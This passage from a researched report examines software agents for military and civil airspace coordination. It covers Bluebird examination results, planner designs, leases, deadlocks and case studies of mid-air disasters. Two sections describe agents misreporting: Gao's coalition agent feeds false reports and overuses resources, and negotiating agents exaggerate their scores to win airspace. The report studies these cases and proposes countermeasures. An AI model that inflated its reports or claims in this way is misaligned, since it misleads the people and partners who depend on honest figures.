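The evidence for Mallard is limited. Kent and colleagues took British controllers and instructors through example scenarios, and the controllers found Mallard's reasoning broadly familiar and its manoeuvres sound. They also ran Mallard on a few simple training scenarios, in which it resolved conflicts without creating new ones. They reported no success rate and left full testing for later.

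*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes an examination of two other Bluebird agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its designers drew from interviews with controllers, and Falcon adjusts the routes and heights of all the aircraft numerically until it finds an efficient set. Each agent controlled three half-hour simulator exercises from the five-month course that NATS trainees take first. Its developers had not seen the exercises, and instructors graded the agent on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors.

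Both agents failed the examination in January 2025. Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. After changes to its rules, Hawk retook the examination that August and failed again because it was satisfactory in every area except safety.

Neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the minimum, but the examiners lowered both safety grades because the agents had not *ensured* separation, which means giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more. Hawk failed to do so six times and also issued one unsafe clearance. A developer who counted only losses of separation would have given both agents full marks. Mallard's simulated radio failures address this weakness, though nobody has yet published an examination of Mallard.

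The grades are reasonably trustworthy. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. Their rankings agreed moderately well (a correlation of 0.59) and were no less consistent for the agents than for the trainees.

Limited computing time also affected performance. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS said that his team had to shorten one agent's look-ahead so that it could keep up with the examination. The agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon blamed processing power, not the agent's method, but that can't fully explain the programme's results, since Hawk improved after its developers changed the rules.

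The next test was to use live traffic. In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta described a trial planned for 2026 in which an agent would receive the same real-time information as the controllers near Southampton but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft. The partners do not appear to have published a result.

In a smaller study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon at work and comment aloud. The display highlighted the aircraft that influenced each decision, which helped the controllers find mistakes. For instance, they noticed that Hawk was treating a faster aircraft as a potential conflict when it was gaining on another by only 12 knots. They found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon, whose complete plans for every flight were "a lot to interpret", and often judged that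 both agents fell short of good controlling. The findings are preliminary, but they suggest that a clear display can lower a controller's trust in an agent when less trust is warranted.

### Three kinds of planner

Mallard and Hawk both follow written rules, and Mallard also uses search. A designer could instead train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and is adjusted to choose those that score well. Or the designer could describe the traffic in words to a large language model and ask it what to do.

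| Planner | Speed | Explainability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based search | Varies with the number of plans it has to simulate, and may be too slow in dense traffic | High, because each instruction traces back to a conflict and a rule | Finds no answer outside its list of remedies, or applies a rule too cautiously |
| Learned policy | Typically milliseconds, after very long training | Low | Acts wrongly in situations unlike its training, or issues a stream of small corrections |
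| Language model | From under a second to many seconds, depending on how much text it generates | Gives fluent reasons, which may not reflect how it reached the answer | Sounds right but gets the content wrong |

Most of the computation for a learned policy happens during training, before the policy is used. Pepper and colleagues estimate that training takes many thousands of simulated hours, and 10,000 hours would take more than eight days at 50 times real time. They also warn that if the simulated aircraft always fly exactly as predicted, the policy may learn those exact paths and do badly with real traffic. This would be a serious risk in the valley, because nobody has thousands of hours of recordings of this mix of shells, drones and helicopters.

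Designers can reduce the stream of small corrections. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained a policy with only five simple actions, then merged each burst of them into one normal instruction. In steering experiments, it performed about as well as a policy with 37 actions. Merging makes the instructions easier for a pilot to follow, but it doesn't explain why the policy chose them.

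The best recent evidence on language models concerns their radio communication. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as the controller for a recorded light-aircraft flight around San Francisco, in 540 simulated conversations. The models reliably copied the form of controllers' speech but often got the operational content wrong. In one example, a model that had been repeatedly answering "Roger" did so again when it should have ended the radar service and passed the pilot to the next controller. Adding more rules to the instructions did not help, and the most detailed set did worst because the model's mistakes accumulated in the conversation. Replacing the model's earlier replies with the real controller's words fixed the problem, but those words would not be available in live use.

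The strongest models in that test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already have more capable successors, and no model in the test had to plan around a conflict. Research on planning has reported similar problems, however. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) lists invented facts, limited recall, slow responses and sensitivity to the wording of the request among the recurring problems in earlier work. It also describes a safer arrangement in which a conventional solver finds the possible solutions and the language model may only filter or rank them by the controller's stated preferences.

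Rule-based search is the best starting point for an on-scene coordinator. The coordinator may have half a minute to judge a proposal, and a plan is easiest to judge when it traces back to a named conflict. A learned policy is more attractive for the last few seconds before a loss of separation, when nobody has time to read an explanation. A language model could turn a hurried radio request into the structured data the search needs, if someone confirms the result.

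### Which parts fail in war

Mallard assumes that aircraft obey their clearances, navigate accurately and fly in normal conditions. In the valley, all three assumptions could stop holding within the same ten minutes. Kent and colleagues say that control should go back to people or to other tools where the assumptions don't hold.

*Unknown aircraft* are missing from the calculation. If the agent knows of 40 users and a 41st is present, it checks 780 pairs and misses the 40 that include the extra aircraft. Carvell and Thomas's team avoided this problem in the Bluebird examination by leaving out aircraft without working transponders and the task of verifying an aircraft's identity. A military agent that detects an unidentified drone can at least assume the drone may turn in any direction, but the protected area would then grow until it blocked the helicopter.

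*Jammed or falsified positions* make the lanes less safe. If two aircraft in lanes 7 miles apart each stray 3 miles towards the other, they end up only 1 mile apart. An aircraft may use the same satellite signal to steer and to report its position. If an enemy falsifies that signal, the aircraft leaves its lane while reporting that it is still inside, and an agent that relies on those reports will predict no conflict. Independent radar tracks could reveal the difference, but radar is most likely to miss low-flying drones in a valley. The civil lanes would not fit there anyway, since 7 nautical miles is about 13 kilometres and the valley is 3 kilometres wide.

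Mallard normally resolves a conflict by giving matching instructions to both aircraft, but a shell in flight can't change course, so only the aircraft can move. The straight-line formula doesn't describe a shell's arc either, so the agent has to treat the whole trajectory as a closed zone. Its emergency remedy is also unreliable, because there may be no vacant height for a helicopter under the shells' path. The only safe default is for the battery to hold its fire until the helicopter is clear, but the agent has no authority to order that.

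## How several agents agree on who may use which airspace

The five users of the valley must fit their plans into the same ten minutes, but they answer to different commanders and may each use different software. The battery's agent may not have access to the helicopter's route, and the special operations team may not want to tell anyone where its drone is going.

There are three basic ways to decide who may use which airspace. A single planner can plan for everyone, each volume of air can have its own agent, or each aircraft can carry an agent that negotiates with the others. These arrangements differ most in how they settle disputes and what happens when a link fails.

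### One planner for everyone

A single planner must know every airspace user's intentions and be able to send them instructions. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) describes such a planner for situations in which one aircraft has priority and the others must make room. The test case is a light aircraft whose engine has failed, so it can only glide and has little choice of route.

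All the aircraft share their planned positions and times in advance. A gliding aircraft plans a route to a landing site, avoiding the others where it can, and sends the route over a data link to a coordinating computer. The computer checks the route for conflicts and sends an instruction to each aircraft in the way.

The priority route never changes at this stage, and the other routes change as little as possible. An aircraft still on the ground waits there. For one already flying, the program searches at once for four kinds of solution, from least to most disruptive: a change of speed, a change of height, a longer path, or a diversion to a holding point. After one second, it uses the least disruptive kind it has found.

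Within each kind, the program looks for the smallest change. For a change of speed, it describes the instruction by a list of numbers, x, giving the change's start time, size and duration, each as a fraction of some limit. It then minimises x·x, the sum of their squares, under two conditions. The instructed aircraft must stay clear of the priority route even if the gliding aircraft runs a little early or late, and the change must not increase the risk between the instructed aircraft and the rest of the traffic. The second condition guards against moving one drone away from the helicopter and into the path of another, but it doesn't separate aircraft that were already too close to each other.

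Tekaslan and colleagues simulated more than 900 engine failures near Washington, D.C., amid recorded civil traffic. In 60 percent of cases, the gliding aircraft avoided every conflict by its own choice of route. The remaining cases produced 575 conflicts, and the program found an instruction for each. Planning, calculation and transmission together took at most 5.7 seconds.

That time does not include the crew's response, and civil radar tracks suggest a turn takes about 17 seconds to show up. Of the 418 instructions to aircraft already flying, 391 began at least 35 seconds before the predicted conflict, but the shortest warning was under 8 seconds. The simulated traffic came from a single 20-minute period with at most 17 aircraft in the air, all of which shared their plans and obeyed instructions.

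In the valley, the helicopter would be the obvious priority user, and the battery could hold its fire just as an aircraft can wait on the ground. But the battery is supporting soldiers under fire and could claim priority too. Tekaslan and colleagues leave several simultaneous emergencies to future work, so a commander would have to rank the two users before their planner could apply the ranking.

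### One agent for each volume

Giving each volume of airspace its own agent copies the way human controllers divide the work. *Automating Simulation-Based Air Traffic Control* (Taylor, 2005) describes how the U.S. Army does this. A pilot entering an area calls that area's controller and reports the aircraft's identity, type, position and intentions. The controller lets the aircraft pass or adjusts its path, then hands it over to the next area's controller.

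Software agents could exchange the same messages. Each would have the final say inside its own volume, so disputes between agents would arise only at the borders. If the receiving agent refused an aircraft, the sending agent would have to hold or reroute it.

Agreement between agents works only for airspace users who report their presence. According to Taylor, platoon leaders often launched small drones without telling a controller or nearby aircraft, and in at least one case in Iraq a drone hit a helicopter.

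The borders are harder to manage when the agents belong to different countries. The Coalition Agents Experiment explored this in a series of demonstrations under an American defence research programme. It grouped agents by country, headquarters and task rather than by volume of air, but it had to solve the same problem of getting separately owned planners to work together. *Software Agents as Facilitators of Coherent Coalition Operations* (Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, 2001) lists control over "semi-trusted software" from partners among the problems to solve.

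The demonstrations were set in an invented African state, Binni, where a United Nations force was trying to separate two armies. One of the armies belonged to Gao, a coalition member that the others distrusted. *Coalition Agents Experiment* (Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, 2002) describes how each agent registered in a shared directory, could advertise what it offered, and exchanged messages in a standard language.

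One of those exchanges dealt with airspace, because an American program was scheduling cargo flights into Binni while a British program planned air attacks there. To help avoid conflicts, a translating agent requested the cargo flight data and passed it to the British program. The agent could translate the data only in part, because the British program required every mission to return to its starting point, while an American mission could be any collection of one-way flights. A planner may miss a conflict with a route that it can't represent, so partners must agree on what a mission is as well as on the message format.

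CoAX relied on people to resolve conflicts between plans. After the air planners changed their targets, a translating agent sent the revised plans to a deconfliction agent, which checked them against the plans of other headquarters. The deconfliction agent compared whole missions first and could break some of them into smaller steps to find a better fit. The operators then adjusted their plans until no conflict remained.

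CoAX handled distrust with *policies*, which are rules that limit an agent's behaviour from outside, whatever its own code does. A policy might require encryption or cap the computing resources an agent can use. When Gao's agent used so much that the others ran short, a guard program detected the excess and automatically reduced that agent's share. Gao also supplied false reports to shift the bombing to a place that suited its army. A resource cap can't detect false reports, because it only limits how much an agent can send. Allsopp and colleagues say that the coalition detected and thwarted the deception, but they give far less detail about how it did so than about how the guard limited Gao's agent.

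Allsopp and colleagues report that previously separate British and American military systems worked together for the first time, but they give no measured delays, error rates or numbers of conflicts resolved. CoAX is good evidence that such systems can be connected, but because the team wrote the storyline, including the attack, it is weak evidence that they would coordinate aircraft safely under pressure.

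### One agent in each aircraft

The AGENTFLY software needs no central coordinator. Each aircraft plans its own route, and those that might collide negotiate with each other. Researchers at the Czech Technical University developed the software with some funding from the U.S. Air Force. In *Czech unmanned flights system to be tested by FAA*, the university's Michal Pěchouček described the idea to Velinger as "a flight without corridors". Mobility Engineering's *Multi-Agent Software for Airspace Control in the Combat Zone* (2009) presented AGENTFLY as a tool for military airspace that would leave ultimate responsibility with people.

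*Decentralized Algorithms for Collision Avoidance in Airspace* (Šišlák, Samek and Pěchouček, 2008) describes a negotiation in which each aircraft subscribes to the flight plans of all the others within radio range. It receives only the next part of each plan, long enough to reveal a collision but short enough to keep the rest of the mission private, which would suit a special operations team.

When two aircraft have plans that would make them collide, both prepare alternatives. Each can go left, right, up or down, speed up, slow down, or keep its plan. Each aircraft gives every alternative a utility, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects factors such as extra distance, fuel and lateness. The two exchange their lists, discard combinations that would still lead to a collision, and choose the pair of plans with the highest total utility. If no combination works, they try larger manoeuvres. If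 several tie, they choose at random, and each can seal its choice before either reveals it, so that neither can change it after seeing the other's.

An aircraft facing several collisions deals with the earliest first, even if that means breaking off another negotiation. Two aircraft may not make an agreement that would cause a new collision earlier than the one it prevents, at least with the aircraft they know about. The process therefore ends, because the aircraft can't keep replacing one collision with an earlier one.

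Negotiating in pairs can still shift a conflict to a neighbouring aircraft. Šišlák and colleagues therefore added group negotiation, in which the two aircraft in conflict can ask others to make space. In their simulations with randomly placed aircraft, group negotiation added the least distance to the flights but needed much more communication and computing. The researchers considered negotiation in pairs the most suitable for existing flight scenarios.

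AGENTFLY combines these methods in layers. If a method has not produced an answer within its time limit, the software interrupts it and starts another. Aircraft that can communicate can negotiate, but if one of them can't, the other must predict where it might go and plan around it. In the valley, the battalion's drone may be able to negotiate with the helicopter but would have to plan around a drone whose radio has failed.

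### When a link fails

| Arrangement | One aircraft loses its link | The network splits |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for everyone | It follows its last instruction or its lost-link routine, and the planner routes the others around it | Everyone cut off from the planner falls back on published procedures |
| One agent for each volume | The same, but at first only one volume has to adjust | Each agent still runs its own volume, but handovers between the two sides stop |
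| One agent in each aircraft | Its neighbours can no longer negotiate with it and must avoid it using their own sensors | Each group keeps negotiating internally, and the groups may reach incompatible agreements |

A single planner has the best overall view, but coordination suffers most if it is cut off. Giving each volume of airspace its own agent limits the disruption, provided that an aircraft approaching a border has somewhere to wait. The helicopter could hover outside the valley, but the jet would need room to circle.

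Agents aboard each aircraft don't need a distant computer, but their failures can be the hardest to notice. An AGENTFLY aircraft learns about its neighbours by radio, so a neighbour that goes silent may have failed or may have flown out of range. An independent sensor could show which, but small drones often don't carry one.

These arrangements can be combined. In the valley, it would be sensible to have one agent grant the contested volumes and to have equipment on each aircraft for avoiding collisions at the last moment. Tekaslan and colleagues recommend a similar backup for their planner, because an aircraft may deviate from its declared plan after the planner has issued its instructions.

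### Leases in the valley

A permanent clearance is dangerous on an unreliable network. If an agent clears a drone into a volume and then loses contact, it can't tell when the volume will be free again. A lease solves part of this problem. It is a clearance that expires at a set time unless the agent that granted it renews it, so both sides know when it ends even if they lose contact.

CoAX used a similar idea in its directory of agents. The conference version of *Coalition Agents Experiment*, by Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, reports that the directory automatically removed a failed agent after a short time. Expiry is harder to handle for airspace than for a directory, because an aircraft may still be in the air when its lease runs out.

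The helicopter and the battery both need the head of the valley, where the landing site is. Suppose again that the helicopter sets off at once and the battery opens fire 180 seconds later. The agent could lease the head of the valley to the helicopter for the first 175 seconds and to the battery from second 180 until second 340, when the last shell lands.

If loading the casualty takes 100 seconds instead of 60, the helicopter will not be clear until 184 seconds. Its crew can ask for a renewal, but granting it would delay the guns, so the agent needs a priority set by a commander. If the radio fails while the helicopter is on the ground, the crew can't ask, and the lease could expire with the helicopter still there. Before firing, the battery should therefore need both an expired lease and confirmation that the helicopter has left, from the crew or from someone who can see it.

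Short leases that users keep renewing are more flexible. If shells fly for 40 seconds and the lease lasts 60, the battery can fire only in the first 20 seconds unless it renews, because a later shell would still be in the air when the lease ran out. To fire continuously for two minutes, it would have to renew at least every 20 seconds.

Leases of this kind need a data link because voice radio can't carry that much traffic. At roughly 6 seconds a message, five users who each renew every 30 seconds would fill a frequency, leaving no time for replies.

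### Breaking a deadlock

Leases don't prevent users from blocking each other. Suppose that the helicopter has picked up the casualty and wants to leave, while both drones want to move to new positions:

| User | Holds | Needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | The head of the valley | The lower valley, to fly out |
| Battalion's drone | The lower valley | The east slope, to watch the ridge |
| Special operations drone | The east slope | The head of the valley, to watch the enemy |

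The three aircraft are deadlocked because none can move until another does, and waiting doesn't help. In a computer, an expired lease frees a file for the next program, but here all three leases could expire with the aircraft still in place and nowhere to go.

Priority breaks the deadlock by determining who gives way. The casualty comes first, so the battalion's drone must leave the lower valley even though the east slope is still occupied. It needs somewhere to wait, such as an empty volume higher up that the agent keeps free. The helicopter then flies out, the special operations drone moves to the head of the valley, and the battalion's drone takes the east slope. Priority alone would not have been enough if the agent had also leased out the empty volume.

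The agent can also prevent the deadlock by numbering the volumes and requiring everyone to request them in ascending order. If the lower valley is 1, the east slope 2 and the head of the valley 3, both drones are requesting higher numbers than they hold, which is allowed. The helicopter holds 3 and is requesting 1, which breaks the rule, so it would have had to reserve its way out before landing. The rule prevents a circle of users waiting for each other, because at least one user in any such circle must be requesting a lower number than it holds.

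The helicopter takes 67 seconds to fly in, 60 to load and 67 to fly out, so the lower valley would be closed to everyone else for 194 seconds. This would waste airspace, because the helicopter would be on the ground for 60 of those seconds.

Strict priority also means that a survey drone at the bottom of the ranking might never get its turn. The agent can raise a user's rank the longer that user waits, but only up to a limit, so that a survey drone never goes ahead of a casualty evacuation flight.

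### When the network splits

Suppose the battalion's agent grants leases on the east slope, and the special operations team's agent is ready to take over if it fails. A jammer then cuts the link between them. The team's agent receives no messages and cannot determine whether the battalion's agent has been destroyed or is still working normally. If the team's agent takes over at once, both agents could grant leases on the slope, and two drones could enter it with apparently valid clearances.

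The solution is to put a time limit on the right to grant leases. The battalion's agent may grant leases for the slope until 60 seconds after its right was last renewed, and every lease must end by then. The team's agent waits 61 seconds after that renewal before granting its own leases, because the two clocks may differ by up to a second. By then all the battalion's leases have expired, although showing that two leases can never overlap takes a formal proof.

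The calculation holds only if the drones leave the volume. A drone that circles when it loses its radio link will still be over the slope at 61 seconds. The agent should therefore grant leases only to drones whose lost-link routine takes them out of the volume before the lease ends.

The one-second clock allowance is reasonable even under jamming. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million takes about 14 hours to gain or lose a second, so two clocks drifting in opposite directions would exceed the allowance after about seven hours. A false satellite signal is more dangerous because it could shift a clock by much more than a second at once.

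Sixty-one seconds is a long time in the valley. The helicopter could fly 3.7 kilometres in that time, nearly the whole distance to the landing site. A shorter lease reduces the wait but makes the system less tolerant of brief interruptions. The table assumes fifty users who each renew halfway through a lease:

| Length of lease | Wait after a split | Renewals per minute | Radio gap that can cost a user its lease |
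|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 11 seconds | 600 | 5 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 61 seconds | 100 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 301 seconds | 20 | 150 seconds |

No setting avoids this trade-off. The CAP theorem, a result in computer science, shows that while a network is split, its parts cannot both keep one consistent record and answer every request. For airspace, consistency should come first, because refusing a request causes delays but granting the same airspace twice can cause a collision. Commanders can reduce these delays by deciding beforehand which volumes each side gets if the network splits. Each side can then use its own volumes without waiting, though it loses access to the rest.

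A broken link also makes position reports go stale. If a jet and a drone are closing at 200 metres per second, 10 seconds of silence adds 2 kilometres of uncertainty to the distance between them. An agent can then be sure that they are still 2 kilometres apart only if the last report put them at least 4 kilometres apart. After 61 seconds, the uncertainty is more than 12 kilometres, four times the width of the valley.

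Leases are less sensitive to old data because they reserve a whole volume. As long as the drone stays inside its volume and the jet stays out, nobody needs to know exactly where in the volume the drone is. Procedural control has always had the same advantage and the same drawback, which is that it wastes airspace.

### Agents that ask for too much

A unit that reserves too little airspace may have to abandon its mission, while reserving too much mostly harms other units. Its staff therefore have good reason to request a larger volume, and for longer, than they expect to need, and an agent built to serve that unit will probably do the same. Each unit may honestly regard the excess as a sensible margin.

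AGENTFLY's negotiation is open to this problem because each aircraft scores its own alternatives. Suppose that one of the two drones must move. The scores below are invented:

| | Battalion's drone moves | Special operations drone moves |
|---|---|---|
| True score for the battalion's drone | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| True score for the special operations drone | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| True total | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Total if the battalion's agent reports 0.5 for moving | 1.4 | 1.5 |

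If the agents report honest scores, the battalion's drone moves. If the battalion's agent exaggerates the loss from moving, the other drone moves instead. The battalion then gains 0.1 and the special operations team loses 0.3.

Šišlák and colleagues designed the method for cooperating aircraft, for which honest scores are a fair assumption. They note that the aircraft could instead bargain by making concessions in turn, using a standard protocol for self-interested agents. The agents would still have an incentive to exaggerate, because who should concede depends on the values each agent assigns to the possible deals.

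Under *priority rules*, a commander, not the agents, ranks the types of mission, and an agent can only state which type applies. Agents then have an incentive to label every request "troops in contact", the highest type. Someone other than the requesting agent should confirm the claim, for example by attaching a casualty request number that the medical staff issued. Plan-and-Avoid needs the same check because it clears the way for whichever route someone has declared the priority.

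*Quotas* limit how much airspace each unit may reserve, so a unit that reserves too much uses up its own allowance. If each unit may reserve 60 volume-minutes an hour, one that takes three volumes for twenty minutes has nothing left for that hour. Fighting is uneven, and a unit in battle may run out while a quiet one nearby has plenty to spare, so a commander must be able to transfer the allowance quickly.

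*Auctions* can make honest reporting each agent's best strategy, at least in theory. In one well-known design, each winner pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. If the battalion's agent exaggerates, its drone stays put and scores 0.9, but the battalion pays 0.3 for the special operations team's loss. That leaves it with 0.6, less than the 0.8 it would have had by reporting honestly and paying nothing.

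Units don't buy airspace from each other, so an auction would require the force to issue credits. Its commanders would have to decide how many each unit deserves, which amounts to ranking missions. Two agents that serve the same battalion could also coordinate their bids. No commander would accept that a wounded soldier must wait because a unit spent its credits that morning. Auctions are better suited to routine traffic, such as resupply and survey drones, where a poor result only causes delay.

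Whichever rule a force chooses, its leases record the airspace each unit reserved, and position reports show what the unit used. If a unit repeatedly reserves airspace for ten minutes and leaves after three, its commander can ask why and shorten its next lease.

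## How airspace coordination fails, with and without machines

In at least four of five notable coordination failures since 1994, some person or machine had information that could have prevented the loss. The information either never reached the person who had to act on it or did not change what that person did. A software coordinator would have helped only if it had the missing information and a working way to deliver it.

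### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives through a no-fly zone in northern Iraq. Two U.S. Air Force F-15s mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, describes who knew what.

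The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft that controlled traffic in the zone, knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, but the F-15 pilots did not. The pilots picked up two radar contacts, could not identify them electronically, and reported this to the AWACS twice. Nobody told them about the Black Hawks. Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once, at a speed, height and distance that made it unlikely he would see their markings. The second pilot could not positively identify them but did not tell the lead pilot.

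Keeping the air picture was the function that failed, because the people who had the picture did not share it with those carrying missiles. The trouble began before take-off, as the operation had never properly integrated the Army's helicopter flights with the Air Force's. One of the hundreds of corrections made afterwards was to put the Black Hawks' flight times on the daily air tasking order.

The Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS, had the authority to stop the interception. The airspace control order required the pilots to report unknown aircraft to this officer, and a superior had repeated the requirement about a week earlier. The pilots didn't comply. The Air Force's investigators gave this little weight because they believed the officer already knew about the interception. If they were right, another report would have added little. Nobody compared the F-15s' two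 contacts with the two helicopters that the AWACS crew knew about.

Software would probably have helped, because a computer can make that comparison in a fraction of a second. An agent could have warned the pilots and the officer that the contacts might be friendly, but only if it had the AWACS crew's information. An agent working only from the daily order would have had no flight times for the Black Hawks and might have told the pilots that no friendly helicopter was due there.

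Checking identification codes would not have solved the problem either. The president of the Air Force board blamed the missing electronic reply on a wrong code in the helicopters' equipment, but GAO found this explanation mistaken.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been cruising at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported on the collision in 2004.

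One controller in Zurich was working two positions, on two radio frequencies, while his colleague rested. Technicians were maintaining the radar system, so his screen did not show the usual conflict warning. They had also switched off the main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own equipment about two minutes before the collision and kept trying to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

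Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received an instruction to climb and the Boeing's crew an instruction to descend from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on each aircraft. TCAS units exchange signals so that the two crews get opposite instructions. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions. The Boeing's crew announced their descent by radio while he was dealing with a third aircraft on his other frequency.

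Zurich predicted the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew then received contradictory instructions from two sources. The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew's choice between them was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

A conflict between two aircraft on steady courses at the same height is the easiest kind to calculate. An agent with its own radar feed could have predicted this one several minutes ahead, when a small change of height would have resolved it, but an agent that depended on the Zurich system might have lost its warning function during the same maintenance. If an agent had first intervened in the last 40 seconds, without knowing what TCAS had advised, it could have made matters worse by giving the crews a third set of instructions.

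### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing its crew of two, and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Between those dates, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot's software had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's identification signal got no reply from the Tornado, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the board, if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would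 have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to anyone else's air picture.

A 2005 report on the Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, criticised the electronic identification system and the failure to combine tracks from different air-defence systems into one reliable picture. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles.

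A very accurate classifier can still be dangerous when friendly sorties far outnumber missiles. If the software mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it will produce about four false missiles over 41,000 sorties, alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen will then be friendly aircraft, but a crew that has trained mainly against missiles will expect almost none to be.

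The first task to fail was keeping the air picture, and nobody then cleared the airspace before the battery fired. More automation of the same kind would have made this worse, since the crew already accepted the software's output. A separate coordinator that knew the Tornado's route home could have contradicted that output, but this battery largely lacked the link it needed to do so, so it would probably have made no difference for the Tornado.

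### Washington, 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, a U.S. Army Black Hawk collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the helicopter's published route let it fly directly beneath an airliner approach path, and nothing in the route's design kept helicopters and airliners apart. The board's statement of probable cause, quoted in AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026), begins with the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to put the route there.

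*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board chairwoman's full analysis for Congress, describes a collision at about 278 feet on a helicopter route with a 200-foot ceiling. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew believed they were under the ceiling. Of 523 helicopter flights on that stretch of the route over 13 months, 260 exceeded the published ceiling at some point.

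One controller in the tower was handling both the helicopters and the airliners, although enough staff were present to divide the work. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" some minutes earlier, when he was handling ten aircraft, and 90 seconds before the collision he had twelve. There were 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes, about one every four seconds.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about a jet that was circling to a less-used runway. Radio interference cut out the word "circling". The instructor pilot answered almost at once that he could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a procedure called visual separation, and the controller approved. Several approaching airliners looked like a cluster of lights in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong airliner.

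A conflict alert sounded just over 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". As before, the instructor said he could see the aircraft and asked for visual separation, and the controller approved it. The controller never warned the jet's crew. The jet's TCAS worked as designed, but it does not issue climb or descend commands that close to the ground.

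Several functions failed one after another. The published route did not separate its users, the controller saw the conflict late, he granted a clearance based on a mistaken sighting, and part of his last instruction never arrived.

### Raft AI's claim about the Washington collision

Raft AI makes Starsage, a system that gives fighter pilots the directions they would otherwise get from an air battle manager, an officer who directs several aircraft at once. Niles reports in *AI Battle Manager Tested* that Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, said of the collision to Fox News, "If the FAA had this technology, that never would have happened." Mishra added that it was "just data, and then execution on the data". The remarks appear to predate the NTSB's findings.

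The claim is most plausible about attention. Starsage assigns one software agent to each pilot, so no agent would have had to handle twelve aircraft at once. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers' average times to notice abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. A program that repeats its calculation every second would not have such delays.

Software could also have warned the jet's crew earlier. The NTSB found that an onboard collision-avoidance system that received other aircraft's position broadcasts could have first alerted them 59 seconds before the collision. By rough civil estimates, a turn takes 41 seconds to show with a controller's approval and 23 without it, so there would have been time for either. The tower's alert left only about 20 seconds, less than both estimates, though pilots who hear an urgent warning should react faster than average. The NTSB concluded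 that even then, a standard safety alert with a definite instruction could have averted the collision.

The data were worse than Mishra's remark implies. The helicopter's altimeter probably misled its crew about their height. AvBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* reports that the helicopter's position broadcast was not working, so an agent would have needed another source, such as radar. It also reports that a more advanced version of TCAS would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react. Those eight seconds presumably start at an urgent warning, whereas the 59 seconds start at the first notice of traffic.

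Execution would have been harder still for an agent. On the same radio frequency, the same press of a microphone switch could have blocked the same words. A message on a screen would have avoided the interference, but Army pilots told the NTSB that they did not normally watch their tablets at low level because the flying was too demanding, and that they could not hear the alerts over the noise. An agent would also have had to decide what to do when a pilot said that he could see the traffic. The controller had the authority to turn the helicopter anyway but did not use it. Software with the same authority might have used it, but only if its designers had decided in advance that it should act on a conflict it had calculated despite a pilot's report.

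The FAA already had records of repeated close encounters near the airport but did not act on them in time to fix the route. An agent could have counted the breaches of the height limit, but it could not have moved the route.

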